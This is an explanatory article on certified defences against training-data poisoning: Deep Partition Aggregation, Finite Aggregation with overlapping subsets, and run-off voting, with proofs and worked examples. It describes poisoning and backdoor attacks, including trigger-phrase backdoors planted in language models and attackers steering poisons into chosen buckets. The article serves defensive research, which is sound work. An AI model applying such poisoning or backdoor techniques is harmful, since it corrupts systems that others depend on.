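# Overlapping partitions and run-off voting for tighter certificates against data poisoning

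## How a vote among separately trained models limits the effect of poisoned data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds samples to a model's training set, or removes some, so that the trained model gives wrong answers on inputs the attacker cares about. Developers collect large training sets from websites, users and contractors, and nobody can check every sample. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 malicious documents hidden in the training text. All of the models learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. This is a good reason to measure an attacker's strength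 by the number of samples rather than their share of the data.

Many defences try to detect and remove poisoned samples, but stronger attacks soon break each new one (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023, *Run-Off Election*). A certified defence instead comes with a proof that a given prediction would stay the same under any change to the training data up to a stated size. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) calls a vote among separately trained models the most popular strategy for provable robustness to poisoning. The baseline among these schemes is Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) (Levine and Feizi, 2020). Finite Aggregation (2022) changes DPA by training the voters on overlapping subsets, and Run-Off Election (2023) adds another round of voting. Both keep DPA's threat model and extend its proof.

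### What the attacker may do

The attacker may insert samples with any content and any label, and may remove samples. Call each inserted or removed sample a poison, and the number of poisons the attacker can afford the attack budget, $B$. If $D$ is the clean training set and $D'$ the poisoned one, the budget limits the size of their symmetric difference, the set of samples that occur in one but not in the other:

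$$|D \ominus D'| = |(D \setminus D') \cup (D' \setminus D)| \le B.$$

Replacing a sample counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, so an attacker with a budget of 10 can add ten images or alter five. Some papers on poisoning count a replacement as one change, so a reader comparing certificates has to check the unit first.

The attacker cannot change the training procedure. The guarantee covers every training set $D'$ within the attacker's budget, so it holds even if the attacker knows everything about that procedure, including the learning algorithm and the random seeds.

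### Split, train, vote

DPA splits the training set into $k$ disjoint subsets. A hash function maps each sample to an integer, and the remainder after division by $k$ determines the sample's subset. For images, Levine and Feizi use the sum of the pixel values as the hash. The hash must depend only on the sample. If the defender assigned samples by their position in a file, inserting one poisoned sample at the top would move every later sample to a different subset and change every subset.

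The defender then trains one classifier on each subset, and these $k$ classifiers are the voters. Training must be deterministic, meaning that the same subset always gives the same voter. For this reason, when training neural networks, Levine and Feizi sort each subset first, so that the order in which the data arrived has no effect, and fix the random seed. They use the subset's number as the seed, which makes the voters' errors a little less alike than one shared seed would.

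At test time, each model predicts a class for the input, and the ensemble outputs the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class with the smaller index.

Each poison falls in exactly one of the $k$ subsets, so the models trained on the other $k-1$ subsets, and their votes, are unchanged. One poison therefore changes at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning class $c$ to a rival $c'$, which shrinks the difference between their vote counts by 2. With $r$ poisons, the difference shrinks by at most $2r$.

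Write $n_c$ for the number of votes that class $c$ receives. The winner stays ahead of a rival $c'$ as long as their vote gap,

$$n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c],$$

is not negative. The last term is 1 if the rival has the smaller index, and so would win a tie, and 0 otherwise. The prediction survives $r$ poisons if every gap is at least $2r$, and the theorem of Levine and Feizi is this condition solved for $r$. The prediction of DPA on an input is the same for every training set $D'$ with $|D \ominus D'| \le \rho$, where

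$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\right)}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

Twenty models vote on a photograph, with nine votes for cat, five for dog, four for deer and two for bird, and the class indices run in that order. Ties go to the class with the smallest index, so cat wins them and the correction is 0. The gap to dog is $9 - 5 = 4$, which gives $\rho = 2$. Two poisons can at worst bring the tally to 7 against 7, which cat still wins, but a third could make it 6 against 8 and flip the prediction. If dog came before cat in the index order, the gap would be 3 and $\rho$ only 1, because dog would win the tie at 7. Since a replacement counts as two poisons, a radius of 2 protects this prediction against one altered training image.

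The proof assumes that a single poisoned sample can change a voter's prediction to any class, even if the voter was also trained on a thousand clean samples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the key worst-case assumption in certificates of this kind. Because of this assumption, the proof doesn't depend on how a voter works internally, so the theorem holds for any deterministic learner, including deep networks.

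The theorem also holds when $D$ is poisoned, which makes it useful in practice because a defender does not know whether somebody has tampered with the dataset. If a prediction by the voters trained on $D$ is certified to radius 2, and the attacker made at most two changes, then the unseen clean dataset lies within distance 2 of $D$ and would have given the same prediction.

Disjoint subsets are not the only choice. Several schemes train each voter on a random sample of the data instead, but they have to estimate the vote shares from a finite number of voters, and their certificates carry a probability of error. Levine and Feizi calculated how much their fixed partition gives up in exchange for certainty. With 60,000 training samples, 50 labels for each voter and 200 flipped labels, random sampling exposes 15.4% of the voters to a flipped label, against at most 16.7% with disjoint subsets.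 That is a small loss. In practice DPA comes out ahead: on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it certifies more than 46% of test images against 10 poisons, while Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, put the randomised schemes below 40%, with an error rate of 0.1% on top. (The threat models differ slightly, so the comparison is rough.)

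### Triggers on the test input

Some attackers also alter the input at test time. In a backdoor attack, the poisons train the model to react to a trigger, such as a sticker on a traffic sign, and the attacker then puts the sticker on a sign they want the model to misread. The theorem holds for any input, including the sign with the sticker. If the votes on that exact picture give a radius of 2, two poisons cannot have changed the ensemble's answer to it.

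The theorem does not guarantee that the prediction would be correct without the poison. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, claim protection against backdoors on the assumption that the trigger would not fool a model trained on clean data. But Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023) argue in *PECAN* that DPA cannot defend against backdoors, and they broke it in experiments with two known attacks. One of these attacks disguises malware by changing the features that a classifier relies on most, which may well fool a clean model too.

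DPA compares the poisoned ensemble with the clean ensemble on the same triggered input. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger demand that the answer on the triggered input match the clean ensemble's answer on the input without the trigger. To meet it, they test each voter with a separate method that proves immunity to small input changes, make every voter that fails the test abstain, and subtract the abstentions from the vote gap. With plain DPA, a radius computed on a clean photograph of a stop sign does not apply to the same sign with a sticker, so the defender has to compute the radius on the input that arrives.

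### Certified radius and certified fraction

The certified radius of a prediction is the largest attack budget under which the prediction provably stays the same. For DPA, this radius is $\rho$. A certified radius measures only stability, so a wrong prediction can have a large radius. When scoring on a labelled test set, Wang and colleagues therefore set the radius of a misclassified input to −1.

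The certified fraction at budget $B$ is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly and certifies to a radius of at least $B$. Suppose five test images have radii 7, 4, 2, 0 and −1. The certified fraction is 80% at $B = 0$, 60% at $B = 2$ and 20% at $B = 5$. The value at $B = 0$ is the accuracy on clean data.

The certified fraction can understate accuracy under a real attack, because it lets the attacker use the full budget separately against each test input, whereas a real attacker poisons the training set once for all inputs. Wang and colleagues give the example of two test images where the budget is enough to flip either one but not both. The certified fraction is 0%, but no single attack can push accuracy below 50%. For DPA with 50 voters on CIFAR-10 and a budget of one poison, they measured a certified fraction of 67.85% and an accuracy of at least 68.79% under the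 worst single attack. Levine and Feizi call the certified fraction "certified accuracy", which makes it easy to confuse the two quantities.

### How many voters

The main decision in building such an ensemble is the number of voters, $k$. The vote gap is at most $k$, so the certified radius is at most $k/2$, and a large radius needs many voters. But each voter trains on only $1/k$ of the data, so adding voters makes each one less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on the image datasets CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits), and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median radius in the table is the budget at which the certified fraction is 50%.

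| Dataset | Voters ($k$) | Training samples per voter | Accuracy of one voter | Accuracy of the vote, clean data | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |
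| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

A voter trained on 20 examples can classify digits passably, and increasing the number of voters from 1,200 to 3,000 still raises the median radius. Photographs are harder to classify. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, the vote gets fewer than half of the clean test images right, so it has no median radius.

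The median does not show what happens at large budgets, though. In the DPA results that Wang and colleagues report for CIFAR-10, 50 voters certify 46.44% of test images at a budget of 10, and 250 voters certify 44.31%. At a budget of 20, 50 voters certify 19.36% and 250 voters certify 34.01%. Beyond a budget of 25, 50 voters cannot certify any images, while 250 voters still certify 13.55% at a budget of 50. The best $k$ therefore depends on the budget the defender wants to guard against.

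Larger ensembles lose accuracy because each voter has too little data. Levine and Feizi also built a variant for attackers who can only change labels. In this variant, every voter learns image features from the whole training set without labels and takes labels only from its own subset. With 1,000 voters on CIFAR-10, a single voter reaches 75.83% accuracy, and the median test image withstands 392 label flips. Classical ensemble methods, which aim for accuracy, instead give each model about half of the data, so one poisoned example would reach about half of the models. Some kinds of data cannot be split into many parts without losing too much accuracy. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) partitions the links of a citation network among the voters, and beyond about 30 partitions the ensemble does worse than a plain neural network that ignores the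 links.

There may be a limit to how much voting on partitions can be improved. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best robustness any defence can reach. Improving by a constant factor would still be useful, because the median radius on CIFAR-10 is only 9.

### Where the bound is pessimistic

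Real attacks do far less damage than the certificate allows for. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that manipulated 10% of a preference dataset, the human judgements that developers use to tune a language model. For one of its target topics, the attack succeeded in 35.7% of cases against a single one-billion-parameter model and in 1.49% against a vote of twenty models. Twenty voters can never certify a radius above 10, so no certificate of this kind comes close to explaining that result. Much of the difference must come from the assumption that one poisoned example is enough to control a voter. The plurality bound is also loose in two other places, and a defender can remove some of that looseness without knowing anything about how the voters learn.

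The bound assumes that every poisoned sample cuts the gap by 2, as if each one reached a voter that backs the winner. Only nine of the twenty voters back cat. A poisoned sample that captures one of the six deer and bird voters can cut the gap between cat and dog by only 1, and one that captures a dog voter cannot cut it at all. A poisoned sample assigned to a voter at random would cut the gap by at most $(9 \times 2 + 6 \times 1)/20 = 1.2$ on average. Plain DPA must still assume 2, because the attacker picks the sample and can pick one that hashes to a cat voter. Overlapping subsets send each sample to several voters, and the attacker will rarely find a sample whose voters all back cat, so the bound can usually assume a smaller cut per voter.

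The plurality count also discards information. The six voters that choose deer or bird score every class, so each of them ranks cat against dog, but the vote counts only their top choice. If all six score cat above dog, then fifteen of the twenty voters do, yet the certificate still rests on 9 votes against 5. Rezaei and colleagues call this wasteful, and their run-off uses the ignored scores. The waste grows with the size of the ensemble. With 250 voters on CIFAR-10, the average voter is right about 35% of the time, so nearly two thirds of votes go to wrong classes, and on many images a good part of those fall outside the top two.

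## Training voters on overlapping subsets and computing their certified radius

Finite Aggregation (FA), proposed by Wang and colleagues, trains several voters on each sample, so a poisoned sample does its full damage only if all the voters trained on it vote for the winning class. The defender can calculate from the votes how many such samples there could be. If there are few or none, the same vote shares give a larger certified radius.

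### From samples to buckets to voters

FA has two settings, $k$ and the spreading degree $d$. As in DPA, $k$ sets the share of the data that each voter sees, which here is $1/k$ on average. Each sample is used to train $d$ voters, so the ensemble has $kd$ voters.

1. Split the training set into $kd$ buckets with a hash function. For images, this is DPA's pixel-sum rule with $kd$ in place of $k$.
2. Spread each bucket to $d$ of the $kd$ voters. A pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed picks $d$ different offsets $r_0, \dots, r_{d-1}$, and bucket $j$ goes to the voters numbered $(j + r_t) \bmod kd$. The offsets do not depend on the data.
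3. Train each voter on the union of its buckets, with the same precautions as in DPA (sorted samples and fixed seeds).
4. Take the plurality vote of all $kd$ voters on the test input, with DPA's tie rule.

With $d = 1$, every bucket has one voter and every voter one bucket, and FA is the same as DPA.

With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fall into 1,600 buckets of about 31 images each. Each voter trains on 32 buckets, or about 1,000 images, as many as in DPA with 50 voters. However, the defender has to train 1,600 voters instead of 50.

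The smallest interesting case has $k = 3$ and $d = 2$, so there are six buckets and six voters. With offsets 0 and 1, the assignment looks like this:

| Number $i$ | Bucket $i$ goes to voters | Voter $i$ trains on buckets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 5 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 2 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 3 |
| 5 | 5 and 0 | 5 and 4 |

Each voter trains on two of the six buckets, a third of the data. A poisoned example in bucket 2 can change only the votes of voters 2 and 3.

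Voter $i$ receives bucket $(i - r_t) \bmod kd$ for each of the $d$ offsets $r_t$, so every voter gets exactly $d$ buckets. Wang and colleagues require any spreading rule to give all voters the same number of buckets.

In an example this small, the choice of offsets matters a lot. With offsets 0 and 3 instead, voters 0 and 3 would both train on buckets 0 and 3. The six voters would form three pairs with identical data, and apart from the random seeds the defender would have trained plain DPA twice. Such duplication is unlikely in larger ensembles. Two voters share $d(d-1)/(kd-1)$ buckets on average. For $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, this is about 0.6 buckets out of the 32 each voter trains on, so most pairs of voters have little or no data in common.

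### One poison still reaches the same share of the voters

In FA, a poison reaches $d$ voters instead of one, but there are also $d$ times as many voters. The share it reaches is therefore $d/(kd) = 1/k$, the same as in DPA. With $k = 50$, one poison reaches 2% of the voters whether $d$ is 1 or 32.

If the average voter trains on $1/k$ of the samples, then the average sample reaches $1/k$ of the voters. Both fractions equal the number of pairs in which a voter trains on a sample, divided by the number of possible pairs. For a fixed $k$, overlap alone therefore doesn't increase the share of voters that an attacker can influence by poisoning an average sample.

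Overlap also leaves the voters about as accurate as in DPA, since each trains on the same amount of data. Wang and colleagues checked this on all three image datasets. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, the average voter's accuracy was 56.15% in DPA and 56.27% in FA with $d = 32$. The largest change was on traffic signs, where it fell from 74.47% to 73.09% with $k = 50$ and $d = 16$. So FA mostly produces the same vote shares as DPA, and any gain in certified radius has to come from a tighter bound on how much the attacker can change them.

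### What one poisoned bucket can cost the winner

Suppose the ensemble chooses class $c$ on a test input, and let $c'$ be a rival class. As in DPA, assume that one poison can control every voter that trains on it. The attacker does the most damage by making each of these voters choose $c'$. As with the cat and dog voters earlier, this shrinks the vote gap between $c$ and $c'$ by 2 for each voter that originally chose $c$, by 1 for each that chose a third class, and by 0 for each that already chose $c'$.

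The poisoning power of a bucket is the sum of these costs over the $d$ voters that train on it. The name comes from Rezaei and colleagues, who restate the result of Wang and colleagues in whole votes. Write $n_{c|j}$ for the number of votes that class $c$ receives from the voters of bucket $j$. Then the power of bucket $j$ in favour of $c'$ is

$$\mathrm{pw}_j(c') = d + n_{c|j} - n_{c'|j}.$$

If the five voters of a bucket choose cat, cat, dog, bird and cat, the bucket's power to help dog overtake cat is $2 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7$, or $5 + 3 - 1$ by the formula. If all five chose cat, the power would be 10, the maximum for $d = 5$.

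Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues turns these powers into a guarantee. The prediction $c$ is the same for every training set $D'$ with $|D \ominus D'| \le B$ if, for every rival $c'$,

$$\text{the sum of the } B \text{ largest values of } \mathrm{pw}_j(c') \;\le\; n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c].$$

The right-hand side is the vote gap, now counted over $kd$ voters. Wang and colleagues divide both sides by $kd$ to get vote shares, which doesn't change the result.

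Suppose the attacker inserts or removes at most $B$ samples in total. The hash of a sample depends only on that sample, so all other samples stay in their buckets and at most $B$ buckets are poisoned. Voters that use none of the poisoned buckets have the same training data as before, and because training is deterministic, they cast the same votes.

The remaining voters have at least one poisoned bucket, and each lowers the gap by at most 2, 1 or 0, depending on its original vote. The sum of the poisoned buckets' powers includes all of these voters, so it is an upper bound on the total drop. A voter with several poisoned buckets is counted more than once, but this cannot make the sum too low because none of these amounts is negative. The attacker chooses which $B$ buckets to poison, but no choice has more total power than the $B$ strongest buckets. If the sum of their powers does not exceed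 the gap, the gap cannot fall below zero and $c$ still beats $c'$. If this holds for every rival, $c$ remains the winner.

A second poisoned sample in the same bucket affects the same $d$ voters as the first, and the proof already counts those voters as compromised. The attacker therefore does best to put each poisoned sample in a different bucket. This is easy for anyone who knows the hash, because changing the brightness of a few pixels is enough to move an image to any bucket.

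### Computing the radius

The theorem leads directly to an algorithm. Given the votes of all $kd$ voters on one input:

1. Count the votes and find the winner $c$.
2. For each rival $c'$, compute the gap $n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$.
3. Compute $\mathrm{pw}_j(c')$ for each of the $kd$ buckets, and sort the buckets from strongest to weakest.
4. Subtract the powers from the gap in that order, and stop before the subtraction that would make the gap negative. The number of subtractions is the radius against $c'$.
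5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other rivals. The certified radius is the smallest result.

This takes very little compute compared with training. For ten classes, $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, step 3 needs about 460,000 additions per image across all nine rival classes, plus nine sorts of 1,600 numbers.

Published versions differ by one in what they return. The pseudocode of Rezaei and colleagues returns the number of poisons needed to overturn the vote, which is one more than the radius, the number the prediction survives. Their gap is also one larger than that of Wang and colleagues, because they add 1 when the winner would win a tie, whereas Wang and colleagues subtract 1 when it would lose a tie. Either convention works, but an implementation that takes the gap from one and the stopping rule from the other can report a radius that is too large.

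In DPA, the defender only has to check the class closest to the winner, but in FA they have to check every rival, because the powers depend on which voters back the rival as well as how many. For example, suppose $k = 13$, $d = 3$ and the offsets are 0, 1 and 2, so that each bucket goes to three neighbouring voters in a ring of 39. In order around the ring, the votes are dog, cat, cat, repeated nine times, then one dog, nine deer and two birds. Cat has 18 votes, dog 10 and deer 9, and cat wins ties.

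The strongest buckets against dog reach two cat voters and one dog voter, so they have a power of 4, and the gap of 8 to dog withstands two poisons. The same buckets reach no deer voters, so their power against deer is 5, and the gap of 9 withstands only one. Deer, the third-placed class, therefore limits the certified radius to one poison. Checking only the runner-up, dog, would give a radius of two.

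### Why the bound never falls below DPA's

A bucket's power is at most $2d$, and it reaches $2d$ only when all $d$ of its voters vote for the winner. Counting every poison at $2d$ would give the condition $2dB \le n_c - n_{c'} - \mathbb{1}[c' < c]$. Dividing by $kd$ gives DPA's condition for an ensemble with the same $k$ and the same vote shares, apart from a smaller tie correction. Theorem 2 uses the actual powers, which are never larger than $2d$, so on the same votes its radius is at least as large as the radius from counting every poison at $2d$.

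When $d = 1$, the certificate is the same as DPA's. Each bucket then has a power of 2, 1 or 0, and the attacker starts with the buckets whose voters back the winner. The gap is at most the winner's vote count, so it closes before the attacker has used more than half of those voters. Every poison needed to close the gap therefore reduces it by 2.

The tie correction is always one vote, so it is also proportionally smaller in FA, at one vote in 1,600 when $d = 32$, compared with one in 50 for a 50-voter DPA ensemble. This difference matters most when the budget is close to the maximum that $k$ allows. Wang and colleagues attribute an extra gain on traffic signs to it, at a budget of 24 with $k = 50$.

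The comparison holds for a fixed set of votes. In practice, the two trained ensembles vote slightly differently, and in a few of the measured settings with small $d$, FA certified a fraction of a percentage point fewer images than DPA.

### Twelve voters and one poison

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a photograph of a cat. In a DPA ensemble of six voters, three vote for cat and one each for dog, deer and bird. One poison can switch a vote from cat to dog, leaving the two classes tied at two votes each. If dog has the smaller class index, it wins the tie, so the certified radius is 0.

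The FA ensemble has $k = 6$ and $d = 2$, so there are twelve voters. Six choose cat and two choose each of the other three classes, the same shares as before. Each bucket goes to two neighbouring voters, and every second voter in the ring chooses cat, so every bucket reaches exactly one cat voter and one voter for another class.

One poison can now take one vote from cat and give two to dog. This lowers cat's lead from $4/12$ to $1/12$, so cat still wins. The algorithm gives eight buckets a power of 3 against dog, because their other voter chooses deer or bird. The remaining four have a power of 2, because their other voter already chooses dog. The gap is 4, or 3 if dog wins ties. One poison has a power of at most 3, which doesn't exceed the gap in either case. Two poisons can have a total power of 6, which does, so the radius is 1 under either tie rule.

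Increasing the radius from 0 to 1 is a modest gain, and it depends partly on the tie rule. If cat has the smaller class index, it wins the two-against-two tie in DPA, which then also certifies a radius of 1.

The order of the votes also matters. If the six cat voters are next to each other in the ring, five buckets reach two cat voters each and so have a power of 4, the full $2d$. One poison is then enough to cause a tie, and FA certifies no more than DPA. Overlap helps only when the voters that share a bucket disagree about the input. This is one reason to spread the buckets with pseudo-random offsets and to choose $d$ larger than 2, because the voters in a larger group are much less likely to all vote for the winner.

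### How far overlap can raise the radius

Theorem 2 is enough to work out how large the gain can get. Let $m = (n_c - n_{c'})/kd$ be the margin between the winner and its closest rival as a share of all votes, and ignore the tie correction. The best case for the defender is a spread in which every bucket's voters mirror the whole ensemble, with the same share of cat voters, dog voters and so on. Every bucket then has a power of $d(1 + m)$, and the gap is $kdm$. The number of poisons the gap can absorb is

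$$\frac{kdm}{d(1+m)} = \frac{km}{1+m},$$

compared with $km/2$ for DPA.

No spread can do better under this theorem. Each voter belongs to exactly $d$ buckets, so the powers of all $kd$ buckets add up to $d$ times the total reduction in the vote gap from flipping every voter, and their average is $d(1+m)$. If some buckets are weaker than average, others are stronger, and the theorem assumes that the attacker picks the strongest. Theorem 2 therefore always certifies a radius between DPA's bound and $km/(1+m)$, up to rounding.

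The ratio between the two bounds is $2/(1+m)$. It stays below 2, and it comes close to 2 only when the margin is near zero and there is hardly any radius to double. The absolute gain is

$$\frac{km}{1+m} - \frac{km}{2} = \frac{km(1-m)}{2(1+m)}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $m^2 + 2m - 1 = 0$, so the gain is largest at $m = \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.41$. The gain there is about $0.086k$ poisons, or about 4 for $k = 50$ and 21 for $k = 250$. The table lists the whole-number radii for an input on which the winner also wins ties.

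| Margin $m$ | DPA, $k = 50$ | Ceiling for FA, $k = 50$ | DPA, $k = 250$ | Ceiling for FA, $k = 250$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 41 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 14 | 50 | 71 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 18 | 75 | 93 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 22 | 100 | 111 |
| 1.0 | 25 | 25 | 125 | 125 |

When the vote is unanimous, every bucket has full power, so overlap does not raise the maximum radius above $k/2$. Overlap increases the radius most for inputs with a clear but contested winner.

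Real ensembles stay well short of the ceiling because each bucket reaches only a small sample of $d$ voters, and some buckets reach far more of the winner's supporters than others. The attacker needs to poison only a few of these buckets. For example, with $k = 50$, half the voters might choose cat on some input, a tenth dog and the rest other classes, so $m = 0.4$. As a rough model, we can treat each bucket's voters as independent draws from the ensemble.

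With $d = 5$, one bucket in 32 has five cat voters, which is about 8 of the 250 buckets. An attacker with a budget of 10 can use most of it on these buckets. Poisoning one of them reduces cat's lead by as large a share of the total vote as a poisoned sample can in DPA, so the radius stays at 10. With $d = 16$, the chance that all of a bucket's voters choose cat is 1 in 65,536. Poisoning one of the most damaging of the 800 buckets still reduces cat's lead by about 28 or 29 votes, compared with an average of 22.4, and the radius is about 11.

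As $d$ grows, the strongest buckets approach the average slowly, because the spread between buckets shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{d}$. In the same model, a radius of 12 takes a $d$ of around 50, and 13 takes around 250, which means training 12,500 voters. The radius cannot exceed 14. This slow growth agrees with Wang and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, where the images whose radius increased gained an average of 1.02 poisons at $d = 16$ and 1.18 at $d = 32$.

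### Infinite Aggregation and random subsampling

If the hash functions are random and $d$ grows without limit, each subset includes each training sample independently with probability $1/k$. The vote share of a class becomes the probability that a model trained on such a random subset predicts that class. Wang and colleagues call this classifier Infinite Aggregation. It is the same as the binomial selection scheme that Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. Increasing the spreading degree from $d = 1$ therefore moves the method from DPA toward random subsampling.

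In this limit, an inserted sample is exactly the defender's best case. It lands in a random $1/k$ of the subsets, and before the insertion, models trained on those subsets voted just like the whole ensemble. Its power, as a share of the votes it reaches, is $1 + m$. Removing an existing sample can do more damage if the models trained on it voted for the winner by a larger margin than the others did. The certificate that Wang and colleagues derive for Infinite Aggregation covers both cases by including one power for each existing sample, which the attacker may remove, and an unlimited supply of insertions with a power of $1 + m$. The certificate holds if the $B$ largest powers, divided by $k$, add up to no more than the margin.

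Wang and colleagues argue that this is a closer estimate of the attacker's strength than the certificates for random subsampling, which use only the margin between the top two classes. That is doubtful for an attacker who only inserts samples. A random subset avoids all $B$ inserted poisons with probability $(1 - 1/k)^B$, and models trained on these clean subsets vote as before. If all the other models switch to the rival, the winner stays ahead as long as

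$$(1 - 1/k)^B (1 + m) \ge 1,$$

which allows $B$ to grow to about $k \ln(1 + m)$. The older margin-only certificates reduce to this for insertions. For $k = 50$ and $m = 0.4$ they certify 16 insertions, while the sum of powers certifies 14, because it counts a subset with two poisons twice.

This advantage requires the defender to know the exact margin, which nobody can compute because a dataset the size of CIFAR-10 has $2^{50{,}000}$ possible subsets. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, instead estimate the vote shares by training 1,000 models on random subsets drawn with replacement. To account for sampling error, they replace the winner's share with a lower confidence bound and the runner-up's with an upper one. They allow a 0.1% chance that any certificate on the test set is wrong. They divide this error probability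 equally among the 10,000 test images, then among the ten classes.

Such strict confidence bounds are wide. If 500 of the 1,000 models choose cat and 100 choose dog, the observed margin is 0.4. But the lower bound for cat is about 41% and the upper bound for dog is about 16%, so the certificate must use a margin of 0.25. For random subsets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the smaller margin reduces the certified number of insertions from 16 to about 11.

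The problem is worse in a deployed system, which has no fixed number of inputs to divide the error budget among. Wang and colleagues point out that the total chance of a wrong certificate then keeps rising as new inputs arrive. The operator could reserve ever smaller error budgets for later inputs, but the confidence bounds would widen and the certified radii would shrink.

FA has no error probability because the defender trains all $kd$ voters and counts every vote. Random subsampling certifies an ideal classifier with too many voters to train, so the defender estimates its vote from a sample. FA resembles that ideal classifier more closely as $d$ grows, but its proof does not depend on the resemblance. Certificates at $d = 2$ and $d = 32$ both hold with certainty and differ only in radius.

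In exchange, FA needs deterministic training, whereas the theorem of Jia and colleagues also covers learners that produce a different model on every run, because the vote shares already average over that randomness. Jia and colleagues also count a modified sample as one change, so their radii and FA's are in different units when an attacker alters existing data.

### One attack against a whole test set

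The certified radius applies to each input separately, but the bucket powers can also be used to bound accuracy when a single attack affects all test images at once. Wang and colleagues fix a set of $B$ buckets that the attacker may poison and certify each test image using only the powers of those buckets. The share of images that are both correct and certified is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack confined to that set. The lowest share over all possible sets of $B$ buckets is a guarantee for the whole test set.

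This calculation is exact but quickly requires too much computation. With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, there are 1,600 sets to check for one poisoned sample, about 1.3 million for two, and around $3 \times 10^{25}$ for ten. Wang and colleagues ran it only for one poisoned sample.

In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) compute the largest number of predictions that one attack can change at once. They do this by solving a binary integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which every unknown is 0 or 1. They also replace bagging's random subsampling with a deterministic, hash-based rule, which limits how many voters any one poison can reach.

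## Adding a second round between the two leading classes

Finite Aggregation changes each voter's training data but still counts only first choices. Run-Off Election (ROE), by Rezaei and colleagues, uses the same trained voters but counts their votes differently. The two leading classes from the first round meet in a second, as in a French presidential election, but the voters don't need to vote again because their preferences between all the classes are already known.

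### The rule

The last layer of a neural network computes one number for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the highest logit. A plurality vote counts only the predictions and does not use the logits. Here $s_i(c)$ denotes the logit, or score, that voter $i$ gives class $c$ on the test input. The run-off rule has two rounds.

1. Take a plurality vote. The two classes with the most votes, $c_1$ and $c_2$, go into the final.
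2. Every voter backs whichever finalist it scores higher, so $c_1$ receives $\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i(c_1) > s_i(c_2)]$ votes. The finalist with more votes is the prediction.

In both rounds, ties go to the class with the smaller index.

In the earlier twenty-voter example, cat (nine votes) and dog (five) go into the final. Their own voters back them again, so the result depends on the six deer and bird voters. If five of those six score cat above dog, cat wins the final by 14 votes to 6. The table also lists cat's head-to-head votes against the other two classes.

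| Cat against | First choices | Head-to-head vote |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 9 to 5 | 14 to 6 |
| Deer | 9 to 4 | 13 to 7 |
| Bird | 9 to 2 | 15 to 5 |

Only the first row affects the prediction. The defender needs the other two rows to compute the certified radius, because an attacker could replace dog with deer in the second round.

The defender doesn't have to retrain anything, but does have to store every voter's score for every class. With 250 voters and ten classes, that means 2,500 numbers per test input instead of 250 predicted classes. The rule works for any ensemble whose voters score every class, including DPA and FA. One poison in a DPA ensemble can still change at most one vote in each round, because the other voters' scores stay the same.

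In the second round, each model casts one vote for whichever of the two classes it scores higher, so a poisoned model has only one vote, however extreme its scores are. If the models' scores were added up instead, a single poisoned model could give "dog" a score of a million and outweigh all the others.

### How the eliminated classes' voters move the gap

Let $g$ be the lead of $c_1$ over $c_2$ in round one, and let $T$ be the number of voters whose first choice did not reach the final. If a share $q$ of these $T$ voters prefers $c_1$, its lead in the final is

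$$g + qT - (1-q)T = g + (2q-1)T.$$

In the example, $g = 4$, $T = 6$ and $q = 5/6$, so the lead grows from 4 to 8. It grows whenever more than half of the $T$ voters prefer the leader.

In larger ensembles, $T$ can be large enough that even a mild preference matters. Suppose 250 voters cast 90 votes for cat, 50 for dog and 110 for the other eight classes. If 60% of those 110 score cat above dog, cat wins the run-off by 156 to 94, and its lead grows from 40 votes to 62. Rezaei and colleagues give a small example with seven voters, in which one poisoned sample can flip the plurality vote but flipping the run-off takes at least two. However, the certified radius does not grow in proportion to the lead, because an attacker can also change which classes reach the run-off.

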